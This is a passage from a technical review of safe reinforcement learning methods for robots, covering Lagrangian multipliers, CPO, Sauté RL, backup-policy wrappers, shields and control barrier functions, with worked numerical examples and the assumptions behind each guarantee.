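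If the temporary budget stays at d, the formula for λ reduces to a PID controller whose three gains depend on two chosen settings and the observer's speed. The new elements are therefore the moving budget and a rule for how fast the observer must be. To use that rule, an engineer would have to estimate limits on how strongly the disturbance can react to cost and how quickly the disturbance can change.

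On OmniSafe's benchmarks, the method cut the rate of violations by up to 74%, their size by up to 89% and the average cost by up to 67%. These are the largest reductions across the experiments, so typical ones would be smaller. A lower average cost is not always an improvement, because an agent far below its budget may be giving up reward.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trace part of the instability to the Lagrangian itself. They ask which λ between zero and a maximum λ_max minimises L when the policy stays fixed. The part of L that depends on λ is λ(d − c), where c is the policy's average cost. It is smallest at λ = 0 if c is below d, and at λ_max if c is above d. The best λ therefore jumps from zero to λ_max as c crosses d, even when the algorithm measures cost perfectly. If d is 25, the best λ is zero for a policy with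 an average cost of 24.9 and λ_max for one with an average cost of 25.1. The ordinary update only softens this jump, by moving λ a short way towards zero or λ_max after each batch.

A simple remedy is to add λ²/(2β) to the expression. The best λ is then β(c − d), up to the maximum, so it grows smoothly with the excess. But λ is still zero for any policy within budget, so a policy near the limit can drift over it again. Yu and colleagues therefore add a second average cost, m, which gives more weight to episodes that earn a high reward after the penalty. This makes λ positive whenever c + m, with m calculated at λ = 0, exceeds d. If m is close to c, λ becomes positive at about half the budget, so a policy with a cost of 20 would still face a penalty.

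A larger β tightens the limit on excess cost but loosens the limit on lost reward. Yu and colleagues prove both limits for problems with a finite number of states and actions, but not for neural networks, which they test by experiment. On HASARD, a set of tasks that an agent plays from camera images, their method earned more reward than a human player in six of 18 settings while keeping its average cost within budget.

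### A separate multiplier for each state

A single multiplier gives cost the same weight in every state. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* that this makes a policy too cautious in open space and not cautious enough near a hazard. They also want a constraint at each step instead of a budget for the whole episode.

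With a per-step constraint, every state x needs its own multiplier λ(x). A robot's position and speed can take infinitely many values, so a neural network has to compute the multiplier from the state. The network can output a large multiplier beside a hazard and one near zero far away from it.

Such networks tend to oscillate even more than a single number does. When training raises the penalty at a hazard, the network also raises it in safe places nearby. Once the policy learns to avoid the hazard, the hazard disappears from new data, and later training can erase the penalty even though the hazard is still there. Zhang, Yang and colleagues consider PID control an unattractive remedy because it adds settings, lacks guarantees and often performs no better than the ordinary update.

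They make two changes instead. The first is a penalty on the square of the violation, which takes effect at once while the multiplier is still catching up. The second concerns how the network learns. For each state they calculate the value that the multiplier should have next,

max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

and train the network to predict it, as in ordinary supervised learning. F(x) is a measure of future violations from state x, and ρ sets the strength of the correction.

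Under standard assumptions, the multipliers provably converge, and any policy the process settles on satisfies the constraint. In the model of the problem, the same action in the same state always has the same result, which is only an approximation on a real floor with changing friction. The trained network can also be used to identify risky states, but the training method does not use this information to stop the robot.

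### Constrained Policy Optimization

Constrained Policy Optimization (CPO) tries to choose each update so that the next policy is within budget, instead of adjusting a penalty afterwards. *Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) starts from the practical difficulty that an algorithm cannot check whether a new policy is within budget without running it, and by then any harm has happened.

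CPO therefore predicts the new cost from the old data. It keeps the states that the current policy πₖ visited and asks how the cost would change if the agent chose its actions in those states with the new policy π. Each update solves the problem

maximise E[Aʳ] subject to C(πₖ) + E[Aᶜ]/(1 − γ) ≤ d and D(π, πₖ) ≤ δ

The factor 1/(1 − γ) turns an average per step into a discounted total. D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much the action probabilities differ between the two policies. The limit δ on this difference defines a "trust region". The limit matters because a policy that acts differently also reaches different states, where predictions from the old data are unreliable.

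Achiam and colleagues prove how far the prediction can be wrong. If the update solves the problem above, the cost of the new policy satisfies

C(πₖ₊₁) ≤ d + √(2δ)·γ·ε/(1 − γ)²

Here ε is the largest change in expected future cost, in any single state, from choosing the next action with the new policy instead of the old one.

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the square root is 0.141, and the bound on the excess cost is 0.141 × 0.99 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.99)², or about 140. The theorem therefore allows one update to produce a policy with a cost of 165 against a budget of 25. If the cost at each step is 0 or 1, the discounted total cannot exceed 1/(1 − γ), which is 100, so the bound does not exclude any policy with these numbers.

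Reducing the permitted excess to 2.5, a tenth of the budget, would require a δ about 3,000 times smaller if ε stayed the same, which would make training extremely slow. Achiam and colleagues acknowledge this problem with a stricter version of the update, which would guarantee that the constraint holds but takes steps too small to be practical. They present CPO as an approximation to that version. The bound does show that an update is riskier when the step is larger, the horizon is longer or actions have a large effect on cost.

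CPO's working algorithm departs further from the theorem. It uses linear approximations of reward and cost and a quadratic approximation of the divergence, estimates all of them from a sample, and calculates a step. It then shortens the step until the predicted cost fits the budget. If it predicts that no allowed step will fit, it ignores reward and takes the step that reduces the predicted cost most. All of these checks use the old batch, so the new policy's true cost isn't known until the next batch arrives.

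CPO also recalculates its multiplier at every update, so it has no running total that could lag. Achiam and colleagues compared it with an ordinary multiplier on simulated robots rewarded for running in a wide circle but required to stay inside a narrower zone. CPO kept the Point robot's cost almost exactly at the limit. With the ordinary multiplier, the four-legged Ant robot stayed roughly within its limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost spiked. Starting the ordinary multiplier at 1,000 kept the Point robot within its limit but greatly reduced its reward.

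In most of these experiments, CPO constrained an enlarged cost that included a learned estimate of the chance of entering an unsafe state soon. This gave it a safety margin and helped it stay within the true limit. However, Stooke and colleagues note that simple multiplier methods matched or beat CPO in Ray and colleagues' later tests on Safety Gym.

CPO's budget still applies to an average. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends CPO to limit how often an episode's cost exceeds the budget. It uses Cantelli's inequality, which limits how often a quantity can lie far above its mean. The inequality guarantees that at most one episode in ten exceeds 25 if the mean plus three standard deviations is no more than 25. With a standard deviation of 5, the mean cost has to be 10 or less, whereas CPO would allow a mean of 25.

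### P3O, FOCOPS and CRPO

P3O, or penalized proximal policy optimization, uses a penalty with a fixed weight κ that applies only above the budget. Zhang, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Penalized Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, add to the ordinary training loss the term

κ·max(0, predicted change in cost + (1 − γ)(measured cost − d))

When the measured cost is 20 and γ is 0.99, the second part is −0.05, so the penalty is zero until an update is expected to use up that margin. No penalty carries over from earlier batches. The method gives the same solution as the constrained problem if κ is at least as large as the largest Lagrange multiplier at the solution. That multiplier isn't known in advance, and setting κ very high to be sure increases the error from using old data, which grows in proportion to κ. P3O beat CPO, FOCOPS and an ordinary multiplier in its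 developers' tests, but in OmniSafe's runs on the easier Point task it earned a reward of only 1.6 and had an average cost of 31. *Incentivizing Safer Actions in Policy Optimization for Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2025) addresses a different weakness, that a penalty of this shape gives the agent no reason to keep a margin. It uses a smooth curve that also gives a small bonus for being under budget. The bonus levels off because one that kept growing would make the agent too cautious to reach its goal.

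*First Order Constrained Optimization in Policy Space* (Zhang, Vuong and Ross, 2020) introduces FOCOPS, which finds the new policy in two steps. The first step ignores the neural network and works out the best action probabilities directly, by multiplying the old probability of each action by exp((Aʳ − λAᶜ)/T) and rescaling the results so that they add up to one. T controls how sharply the policy responds. For the shortcut across the hazard, with λ at 0.6 and T at 1, the factor is exp(−0.2), or 0.82, so the shortcut becomes about 18% less likely before rescaling. The second step trains the network to match these probabilities as closely as it can, leaving out any state where the policy has already moved too far. This avoids CPO's quadratic approximation and the heavy calculation that goes with it. CPO's bound applies to the ideal probabilities and only approximately to the trained network.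 FOCOPS also updates λ from the measured cost with the same kind of rule as the ordinary Lagrangian method, so the penalty can still lag. *CSPO* (2026) accordingly describes it as a primal–dual method, the general name for algorithms that adjust a policy and a multiplier together.

Constraint-rectified policy optimization (CRPO), by Xu and colleagues, has no multiplier. Before each update, it checks whether the estimated cost is above the budget plus a small tolerance. If so, the update reduces cost and ignores reward. Otherwise, it increases reward and ignores cost. With a tolerance of 2, the batches at 60, 50 and 30 would each lead to a cost-cutting update, and the batch at 20 would switch the algorithm back to reward. Xu and colleagues prove that after T updates, the excess cost and the shortfall in reward are each at most a constant times 1/√T, so four times as many updates halve both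 limits. The best earlier result they cite for a multiplier method needs 16 times as many updates to halve its limit on excess cost. The proof applies to a policy picked at random from those that passed the check during training, but an engineer would normally keep the last or the best one. The rate also describes the long run, so the policy can still exceed the budget in the batch after the algorithm switches back to reward.

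### What remains when training ends

All of these algorithms enforce the budget indirectly. They run a policy, average its cost, and change the weights with the aim of lowering the next policy's cost if the average is over budget, or allowing it to rise if the average is under. With OmniSafe's default batches of 20 episodes, the robot in the first example spends 1,200 steps in hazards before λ first changes. Over the four batches it spends 3,200, compared with 2,000 for a policy exactly on budget. The last entry in the log would still be 20, which is within the budget.

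These algorithms use the multiplier, the cost estimates and the trust region only during training, so they do not check or replace the finished policy's actions.

Of these algorithms, the method of Liu and colleagues comes closest to a safety filter. When its learned cost estimate for the policy's action in some state is too high, it tries random changes to that action and picks a nearby one with a lower predicted cost. The algorithm uses this safer action only as a training example, so the environment still receives the original action, even while the agent is learning.

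The policy also has no record of how much cost it has already caused in the current episode, unless a method such as Sauté RL adds one to its observations. Without that record, a Point robot that has spent 60 steps in hazards by the middle of an episode chooses its next action just as it would if it had spent none. Changing the budget d from 25 to 10 after training has no effect until someone retrains the robot, because d appears only in the training updates.

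## Can a running count of cost keep an agent within budget, even while it learns?

A budget-tracking wrapper keeps a running total of the current episode's cost, which an ordinary policy lacks. When the budget runs low, the wrapper penalises the agent, ends the episode or hands control to a backup policy. All three responses affect what the agent learns, but only the last two change what the machine does next.

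### Penalising the agent

Sauté RL adds the unspent budget, z, to the agent's observation. It starts at d, and after each step the wrapper updates it:

z ← (z − cost)/γ

Here γ is the discount factor for cost. Dividing by it accounts for the lower weight of later costs. Sootla and colleagues set γ to 1 in all their Sauté experiments, which reduces the update to plain subtraction. With a budget of 3, an episode might then go as follows:

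| Step | Cost | z afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | 1 | −1 |

At z = 0 the robot has used up its budget but not exceeded it. After the fifth step z is below zero, and it stays there for the rest of the episode because costs are never negative. During that time the wrapper replaces the reward with a fixed penalty, whatever the robot does.

An agent that observes z can learn to cut through a hazard when z is 20 and to drive around it when z is 1. An engineer can also change the budget after training, because it is an input. In a pendulum task, Sootla and colleagues trained one set of policies with starting budgets drawn at random between 5 and 100. These policies kept to budgets of 40 and 80 more reliably than policies trained only at 60, which exceeded the budget in some episodes.

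The main theorem about Sauté assumes an infinite penalty for exceeding the budget. If a policy is optimal under that penalty and its expected total loss is finite, it is also the best of all the policies that stay within budget with probability one. Any chance of exceeding the budget would make the expected loss infinite, so a finite loss means that the chance is zero.

The penalty for going over budget has to be finite in code, so a large enough gain in reward can outweigh the risk of incurring it. Suppose a shortcut earns 10 extra units of reward but has a 1% chance of taking the robot over budget, after which it would lose 500 units in penalties. The expected loss is 5, so the best policy takes the shortcut. If the penalties totalled 2,000 instead, the expected loss would be 20 and the best policy would avoid this shortcut, but it would still take one that earned the same reward with a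 0.1% risk.

Sootla and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, the best achievable result with a finite penalty approaches the best with an infinite one as the penalty grows. In practice, raising the penalty from 0 to 100 per step reduced the number of episodes with unusually high costs, but some returned at 10,000 and 100,000. They blame numerical problems, since ordinary rewards in that task were between zero and one.

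The penalty also has to be lower than the reward the agent would otherwise get. The published code assumes that the lowest ordinary reward is zero, and sets a different value for some tasks. In the Point robot's task, driving away from the goal gives a negative reward, so with a penalty of zero, a poorly trained agent could get more reward by exceeding the budget than by staying within it.

### How well the penalty works

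Sootla and colleagues tested Sauté on the Car Goal task, in which a two-wheeled robot has to reach a goal near a hazard. They set the budget to the average cost of an unconstrained agent, about 20. The table gives costs recorded during training. The 99% quantile is the cost that 99 episodes in 100 do not exceed.

| Algorithm | Reward | Mean cost | 90% quantile | 99% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
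| TRPO, no constraint | 2.96 | 19.9 | 52 | 68 |
| TRPO with a multiplier | 2.91 | 16.7 | 51 | 64 |
| PID multiplier | 2.91 | 13.7 | 48 | 83 |
| CPO | 2.91 | 16.8 | 53 | 73 |
| TRPO with Sauté | 2.81 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

The two multiplier methods and CPO all met an average budget of 20, yet about one episode in ten had a cost of 48 or more. The comparison is a little unfair to them because even the unconstrained agent averaged 20, which left almost nothing to correct, and because none of them is designed to limit the cost of single episodes. Still, Sauté removed nearly all of the high-cost episodes and reduced the reward by only about 3%.

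However, it did not reach probability one. The unrounded mean cost was 0.22, so if 99% of episodes had zero cost, the remaining 1% must have averaged at least 22, which is over the budget. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that a few outliers broke the constraint in their Safety Gym tests. They had also fixed the hazard in place to avoid including problems that no policy could solve. A simulator that places hazards at random may sometimes produce a layout in which no policy can keep the episode's cost within budget.

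OmniSafe's benchmark uses random layouts in its navigation tasks and sets a cost budget of 25. PPO with Sauté had an average cost below 25 on 12 of 14 tasks, but averaged 52 and 47 on the two tasks in which the Car robot presses buttons. With averages that high, many single episodes must have exceeded the budget too. The agent also earned a negative reward on all four button tasks, so it was not doing those tasks successfully either. In Tomilin and colleagues' CRAX tests, PPO with Sauté met the budget in 25% of cases.

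Sauté offers little protection early in training. An untrained network has not yet learned that a low z is dangerous, and it receives the penalty only after it has exceeded the budget. Sootla and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not address violations during training.

*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) introduces Simmer, a method that tries to reduce budget violations during training. It starts with a strict budget and relaxes it in stages, for example from 10 to 25 in steps of 5. Zhang and colleagues' control method instead starts with a loose temporary budget and tightens it. In one version of Simmer, a controller compares the planned budget with the measured cost and moves the actual budget up or down by a limited amount. In another, a small learning algorithm picks the next budget.

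On a pendulum task, both versions had an initial burst of violations, then went over budget in fewer episodes than Sauté. On Safety Gym tasks, a fixed schedule combined with a PID multiplier lowered the cost per step over all of training and earned about as much reward as the PID multiplier alone. Sootla and colleagues call the initial burst inevitable for an agent that starts without a model of its environment, and they offer no provable guarantee.

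### Ending the episode

In a simulator, a wrapper can prevent further cost by ending the episode at the limit. Sun, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Exploration by Solving Early Terminated MDP*, define a version of the task in which an agent that exceeds its budget enters a final state, receives a fixed termination reward and earns nothing more. They prove that the best policy for this task is also best for the constrained one if the termination reward is low enough. They assume that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Since the new task has no separate constraint, an ordinary learning algorithm can solve it without a multiplier.

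How low the termination reward must be depends on the task. Suppose a robot loses 1 unit of reward per step for the energy it uses, and needs 100 steps to reach a goal worth 50. Finishing the task earns −50 in total. If termination carries no penalty, the agent does better by driving straight into a hazard until the episode ends. Finishing is the better choice only if the termination reward is below about −50.

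With a suitable termination reward, the agent learns that reaching the limit means losing all the reward it could have collected afterwards. It does not learn how to recover after passing the limit, because its data contain no steps beyond that point. Ending episodes at the limit can speed up learning, since the agent spends no time on states that a good policy would never visit. Sun and colleagues show that this benefit grows with the share of states that are forbidden.

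The agent may also explore too little of its environment. In a simulated maze with lines of lava, an agent acting at random rarely got far from its starting point because touching the lava ended the episode. Sun and colleagues therefore add a network that learns a summary of the agent's situation, so that what the agent learns in one part of the maze helps it in another. They also simplify tasks that allow some cost by ending the episode as soon as the agent incurs one unit of cost. They report that this works on most standard benchmarks, but it fails when the robot must incur a little cost to finish the task.

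OmniSafe's version ends an episode only when the agent has used the whole budget, and its results show how a wrapper can make a log look safe. On four tasks, both early-terminated agents had an average cost of exactly 25.00 with a spread of 0.00, so practically every episode must have reached the limit and stopped there. The wrapper met the budget by stopping the count, while the policy was still driving into hazards. On the easier task with the Car robot and buttons, an unconstrained PPO agent had an average cost of 374. Early-terminated PPO earned more reward on that task than PPO with a multiplier (4.5 against 0.3), which had an average cost of 56.

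On a physical machine, someone has to decide what "end the episode" means. A simulator can stop a car instantly and return it to the start, but a real car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared needs two seconds and 10 metres to stop. If the whole stopping distance is inside a hazard, and the controller runs 60 times a second with one unit of cost per step, the car incurs another 120 units after a wrapper has logged 25 and ended the episode.

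Other machines cannot simply stop. A walking robot whose motors switch off in mid-stride falls over, which may be the harm the budget was meant to limit. A drone without power drops almost five metres in the first second. An aircraft has to keep flying until it can land, so ending the episode safely requires a controller that can fly a further manoeuvre. *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) criticises an earlier method for relying on an emergency stop that can in effect stop time in any state.

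### Handing control to a backup policy

Wendl and colleagues, at ETH Zurich, propose a wrapper called SOOPER that keeps the machine running under a different controller. It needs a backup policy that already stays within the budget, even if it does the task badly. At each step t, the learning policy proposes an action a in the present state s. The wrapper lets it through if

cost so far + γᵗ·Q(s, a) < d

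and otherwise lets the backup policy choose the action. Q is a deliberately high estimate of the future cost if the machine takes action a and then follows the backup policy. The estimate comes from several neural networks that have learned to predict how the machine responds. Where their predictions disagree, the wrapper treats the situation as uncertain and adds to the estimated cost.

Suppose a car has a cost budget of 25, with no discounting, and has used 15. The learner proposes to drive through a gap between two obstacles. The networks predict a future cost of 6, and the disagreement between their predictions adds 5. The total is 26, so the backup policy takes over and drives around the obstacles. After more driving, the predictions near the gap differ less, and the added amount falls to 2. In the same situation, the total is now 23, so the learner may drive through. Sauté would have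 let the car try the gap the first time, because it counts only the cost already incurred.

SOOPER also uses early termination, but inside the learned model, where stopping does no damage. The learner practises on simulated runs that end wherever the backup policy would take over. It then receives a low estimate of the reward the backup would earn from there, so it gains by finding better routes than the backup's that don't trigger a handover. A bonus for uncertain states encourages it to collect informative data. When Wendl and colleagues removed the terminations, costs on two simulated tasks stayed high.

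This design also avoids a problem that Daneshmand and colleagues found with recovery controllers, whose interventions bias common training methods. SOOPER uses its recordings to learn how the machine responds to actions, and it can learn this whichever controller chose the actions.

### What the theorem assumes

Wendl and colleagues prove that, if five conditions hold, then with probability at least 1 − δ every episode during learning satisfies the constraint. The constraint limits the expected discounted cost, so a single drive can still exceed the budget.

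| Condition | What it would mean for a small race car |
|---|---|
| Random disturbances are independent, average zero and follow a Gaussian distribution | A slippery patch at one step does not make the next step more likely to be slippery |
| The machine's response, the reward and the cost change smoothly, at rates with known limits | A little more steering never causes a sudden jump in motion or cost |
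| The response has limited complexity, with a known bound | Measurements in one place reveal how the car behaves nearby |
| The backup policy meets the budget under every model that is plausible at the start | A driver trained in simulation also stays within budget on the real track |
| The learned model's error margins contain the true response everywhere, in every episode | The networks are never confident and wrong |

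The second condition fails even in Wendl and colleagues' own race-car experiments. The cost there is the car's kinetic energy while it touches an obstacle, so it jumps from zero to a positive number at the obstacle's edge. They also replace the statistical model in the proof with the group of neural networks, whose error margins they could check only by experiment. The last condition is the hardest to verify on a real machine, because it covers states the machine has not yet visited. The first condition is less restrictive than it looks, since Wendl and colleagues note that the proof extends to a wider class of disturbances.

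*Beyond Hard Constraints* (Brahmanage and Kumar, 2026) shows that restricting an agent's actions according to its exact unspent budget guarantees safety when outcomes are predictable, but not when they are random. SOOPER's switching rule also counts the exact cost so far, though the paper does not discuss SOOPER.

Suppose the budget is 10 and an action with zero cost takes the car to open ground or a cluttered corner with equal probability. The backup policy would incur no cost from open ground and a cost of 18 from the corner. The average is 9, so the rule allows the action. If the car lands in the corner, the backup takes over and the episode's total cost is 18. If it lands on open ground, the learner still has its whole budget and may use nearly all of it. The average cost is then close to 14, although the wrapper applied its rule correctly at every step. The theorem's conditions allow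 random disturbances, so this example casts some doubt on the guarantee for machines whose behaviour depends heavily on chance.

Brahmanage and Kumar correct the average by changing how the budget is updated. After each step, the new budget is

lowest expected future cost from the new state + (old budget − lowest expected cost of the action)/γ

In the example, with γ at 1, the action leaves a margin of 10 − 9 = 1. The new budget is therefore 1 on open ground and 19 in the corner, which average 10. Brahmanage and Kumar prove that this rule keeps the expected cost within the original budget. The rule offsets higher costs in unlucky episodes with lower costs in lucky ones, so the car in the corner may still incur a cost of 19 against an original budget of 10.

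The rule requires good estimates of the lowest possible future cost, which the method learns from recorded data. On 38 simulated tasks from the DSRL collection, divided into three groups, average costs were 57%, 67% and 81% of the budget. The agent learned entirely from existing data, so the experiments did not test whether the rule keeps a machine safe while it explores.

### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

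Wendl and colleagues tested SOOPER on five simulated tasks, with five runs of each. They trained the backup policies under slightly wrong physics, such as a different pole length, and used a method called SPiDR to make the policies cautious. The agent then kept learning under the correct physics. The highest average cost at any point in training stayed within budget on all five tasks. On each task, SOOPER's reward also roughly matched or exceeded that of every comparison method that met the constraint.

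Wendl and colleagues usually calculated these costs from batches of 128 episodes, so the results, like the theorem, are about averages. The agents also stayed within budget when random noise of up to 0.25 was added to actions that range from −1 to 1. This offers some reassurance about moderate randomness but doesn't resolve the problem of the cluttered corner.

Another experiment compared the learned backup with a simple one that brakes, on a task where the Point robot had to reach a goal half the usual size. Braking kept the robot within budget, but the agent learned more slowly than with a backup policy that could already reach a larger goal. Agents starting from scratch did not succeed within 200 episodes with either backup.

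The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that received a command 60 times a second. It had to reach a goal behind three tyres, despite delays in its motors and the cameras that tracked it. Hitting a tyre or leaving the arena added to the cost, and hitting a tyre at twice the speed added four times as much. In the first experiment, the backup policy came from a simulator. Over five runs, SOOPER roughly doubled the backup's reward while the average cost stayed within budget throughout learning.

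In the second experiment, the backup policy came from about ten minutes of driving data recorded on the real car, and five more runs gave a similar result. For both experiments, Wendl and colleagues report the mean cost across the five runs with its standard error. These averages are evidence that expected cost stayed within budget for this car on this track, but they don't show how many individual drives went over, which an engineer would need to know to judge a per-episode limit.

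### What earlier methods needed to know

Researchers had explored safely on physical machines before SOOPER, mostly by learning much less at a time. SafeOpt, a form of safe Bayesian optimisation that Sui and colleagues introduced in 2015, tunes a few settings of an existing controller, such as how strongly a drone corrects a tilt. After each trial, it updates a statistical estimate of performance and safety for every setting, including those it has not tried. It then tries only settings that would be safe even at the pessimistic end of the estimate.

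SafeOpt needs at least one setting that is known to be safe before it starts, and a limit on how quickly safety can change between settings. Suppose a setting of 1.0 has a safety margin of 4, and the margin can shrink by at most 10 for each unit of change in the setting. Settings up to 1.4 are then guaranteed to be safe, and a trial at 1.3 may justify going further. If the assumed limit is too low, SafeOpt can choose an unsafe setting that it has calculated to be safe.

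Berkenkamp and colleagues used this approach to tune robots in 2016. Wendl and colleagues describe it as successful on real systems but note that it handles only a few parameters, whereas a neural network policy has thousands. It usually treats a whole trial as a single measurement, so it does not learn which moment was dangerous. According to *Safe Reinforcement Learning in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (2020), methods of this family keep exploring until their safety estimates settle, which generally takes many trials. The paper proposes stopping earlier, once the best route under optimistic estimates lies inside the region already known to be safe.

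Recovery RL (Thananjeyan et al., 2021) can train a neural network policy, and it hands over control much as SOOPER does. Before the agent starts learning the task, it uses recordings that include constraint violations to learn how likely an action is to lead to one. If the estimate for a proposed action is too high, a separate recovery policy acts instead. Thananjeyan and colleagues tested the method on a physical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images. It does not need a backup policy that is already safe, but someone has to record violations first, either in a simulator or on a machine that can survive them. It also has no guarantee like SOOPER's, so its protection depends on how well the recordings cover the dangers the robot will meet.

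## What do wrappers that overrule actions guarantee, and on what assumptions?

Recovery RL offers no guarantee, but several other kinds of safety filter come with a proof that a per-step limit, such as never touching a wall, holds from the start of training. Each proof relies on a model of the machine and its surroundings, so if the model is wrong, the machine can still crash even when the filter calculates correctly.

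### Shields built from a formal model

A shield is a filter that a program computes before learning starts. Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, explain the method with a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Between 0 and 1 litre flows out each second, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in while a valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds to limit wear. The agent has to learn which water levels save energy. The shield is built and used as follows:

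1. An engineer writes the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about the order of events.
2. The engineer also writes an abstraction, a coarse model that must include everything the tank could do but needs no probabilities.
3. A program combines the two into a game, in which the system sets the valve and an opponent picks the worst possible flows. For the tank, this game has 602 states.
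4. The program finds every state from which the system can keep to the rules forever, whatever the opponent does.
5. While the agent runs, the shield permits only actions that keep the game in those states.

The tank's shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could raise it to 99. Below 4 litres, the shield keeps the valve open, because three seconds with it closed could drain 3 litres. A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can correct the agent's choice afterwards. Correcting the choice also works with a policy that has finished training.

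Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the shield enforces the rules and interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some environment that fits the abstraction could then force a violation. The proof doesn't cover environments that don't fit. For example, if a faulty valve let in 4 litres per second, opening it at 93 litres could take the level to 105. The shield would not recover afterwards, because the construction counts the game as won once an observation contradicts the abstraction, and the shield permits every action from then on.

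When the abstraction is correct, experimental results match the proof. In tests with agents that observed only part of their surroundings, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding under Partial Observability* (2022) reports that the shielded agents never broke the safety rules, while the unshielded agents did. Shielding also made the agents learn faster.

### Control barrier functions

A shield needs a finite list of situations, which suits a valve that is either open or closed. For a robot whose position and speed vary continuously, control engineers often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h of the machine's state that is zero or more when the state is safe and negative when it is not. For a robot driving towards a wall, h can be the distance left. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, require the controller to satisfy

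dh/dt ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function that equals zero at h = 0. Far from the limit, h may fall quickly, but at the limit it may not fall at all. They prove that, under mild smoothness conditions, a machine that starts in the safe set and follows this rule never leaves it. If noise or modelling errors push the machine out anyway, the rule steers it back.

Computers act in steps, so in practice engineers often use a version for discrete time. *Safe Polytope-in-Polytope Motion Planning and Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2026) states it as

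h(next state) ≥ (1 − α)·h(present state)

Here α, a number between 0 and 1, sets the largest share of the remaining distance that the robot may use in one step.

Suppose a robot at 9.5 m faces a wall at 10 m, its controller acts every 0.1 seconds, and α is 0.2. The robot may cover at most 20% of the remaining 0.5 m in the next step, which is 0.1 m, so its speed limit is 1 m/s. The policy requests 3 m/s, so the filter cuts the command to 1 m/s. One step later, 0.4 m is left and the limit is 0.8 m/s. After one second, the robot is about 5 cm from the wall, and it keeps slowing as it approaches, without touching it.

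A smaller α keeps the robot further away. With α at 0.5, the filter would have allowed 2.5 m/s. *Safe Overtaking for Autonomous Racing Using Hierarchical Optimization and Learning-Based Control* (2026) notes that a fixed α can be too restrictive for racing, and presents a method that adjusts α while the car drives.

### Predictive filters that keep a backup plan

*Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2018) describes a filter that plans N steps ahead, whereas a barrier function checks only one. At each step, the filter searches for a plan whose first action is as close as possible to the one the policy requested. The plan must respect all the limits and end in a set of states, often ones where the machine is standing still, from which a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely. If the search succeeds, the machine carries out the plan's first action.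 If it fails, the machine follows the rest of the last successful plan, then switches to the known controller.

Suppose a robot 1 m from the wall drives at 2 m/s and can brake at 5 m/s², so it needs 0.4 m to stop. The predictive filter lets it continue at full speed for three steps of 0.1 seconds, because at least 0.4 m is left after each, and then makes it brake. The 20% rule would start slowing the robot after one step.

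This gain depends on an accurate prediction. When the filter has only an uncertain model learned from data, it tightens the limits for later steps of the plan to leave room for growing errors. It then guarantees that the machine respects its limits at all steps with a chosen probability, such as 99%. A later paper, *Predictive control barrier functions* (Wabersich and Zeilinger, 2021), warns that minor deviations from the model's assumptions can make such a filter fail. It adds a second calculation with softer limits, which always has a solution and guides the machine back to states where the original filter works.

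### The nearest safe action

Once a filter has worked out which actions are safe, it has to pick one. A common choice is the safe action closest to the request, which engineers call the projection of the request. In Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, the filter solves

minimise ½‖a′ − a‖² subject to s(x, a′) ≤ 0

Here a is the action the policy outputs, a′ is the action sent to the machine, x is the current state, and s describes the safety limits. The limits can come from a barrier function or a predictive filter, so projection is often the last step of those designs. Suppose the policy outputs 3 m/s forwards and 1 m/s to the left for a robot that can move sideways. If the forward limit is 1 m/s, the filter reduces only the forward speed.

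Markgraf and colleagues assume that the safe actions form a convex set, so any weighted average of two safe actions is also safe. This ensures there is only one nearest safe action. The assumption fails when a robot can pass a pillar on the left or the right but not drive straight ahead, because the average of the two safe directions leads into the pillar. Engineers usually respond by using a smaller convex set, which may rule out one of the two routes.

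The constraint can also come from a neural network. Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, train several networks to predict whether a simulated four-legged robot will still be standing a set number of steps later, and give most weight to the pessimistic predictions. Because their filter has a single constraint, one formula gives the corrected action without a search. With the filter, the robot failed less often when they disturbed it. Longer horizons gave earlier warning of falls but were harder to train and could make the filter too cautious. Such a filter does not need equations of motion, but it depends on the networks predicting correctly in situations absent from their training data.

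### How a correct calculation can end in a crash

The robot at 9.5 m in the earlier example might already have been driving at 3 m/s when its sensors first detected the wall. The filter would correctly calculate a limit of 1 m/s and send that command. But if the motors kept following the old command for another 0.2 seconds, the robot would cover 0.6 m and reach 10.1 m, past the wall.

Timely actuation is one of six assumptions behind the guarantee. The table shows how each can fail in the wall example. To keep the numbers simple, the wall in the table is a line on the floor that the robot can cross.

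| Assumption | How it can fail | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The model is correct | The rule treats speed as changing at once, but the robot brakes at 5 m/s² | From 3 m/s the robot needs 0.9 m to stop, and it has 0.5 m |
| The state is known | The position sensor reads 0.2 m too low | The robot creeps towards 10.2 m |
| Disturbances stay within a known bound | The filter allows for none, but a sloping floor adds 0.1 m/s | The robot settles at about 10.05 m |
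| Commands take effect on time | The old command persists for 0.2 seconds | The robot reaches 10.1 m |
| A safe action always exists | A forklift approaches from behind | Stopping and driving on both end in a collision |
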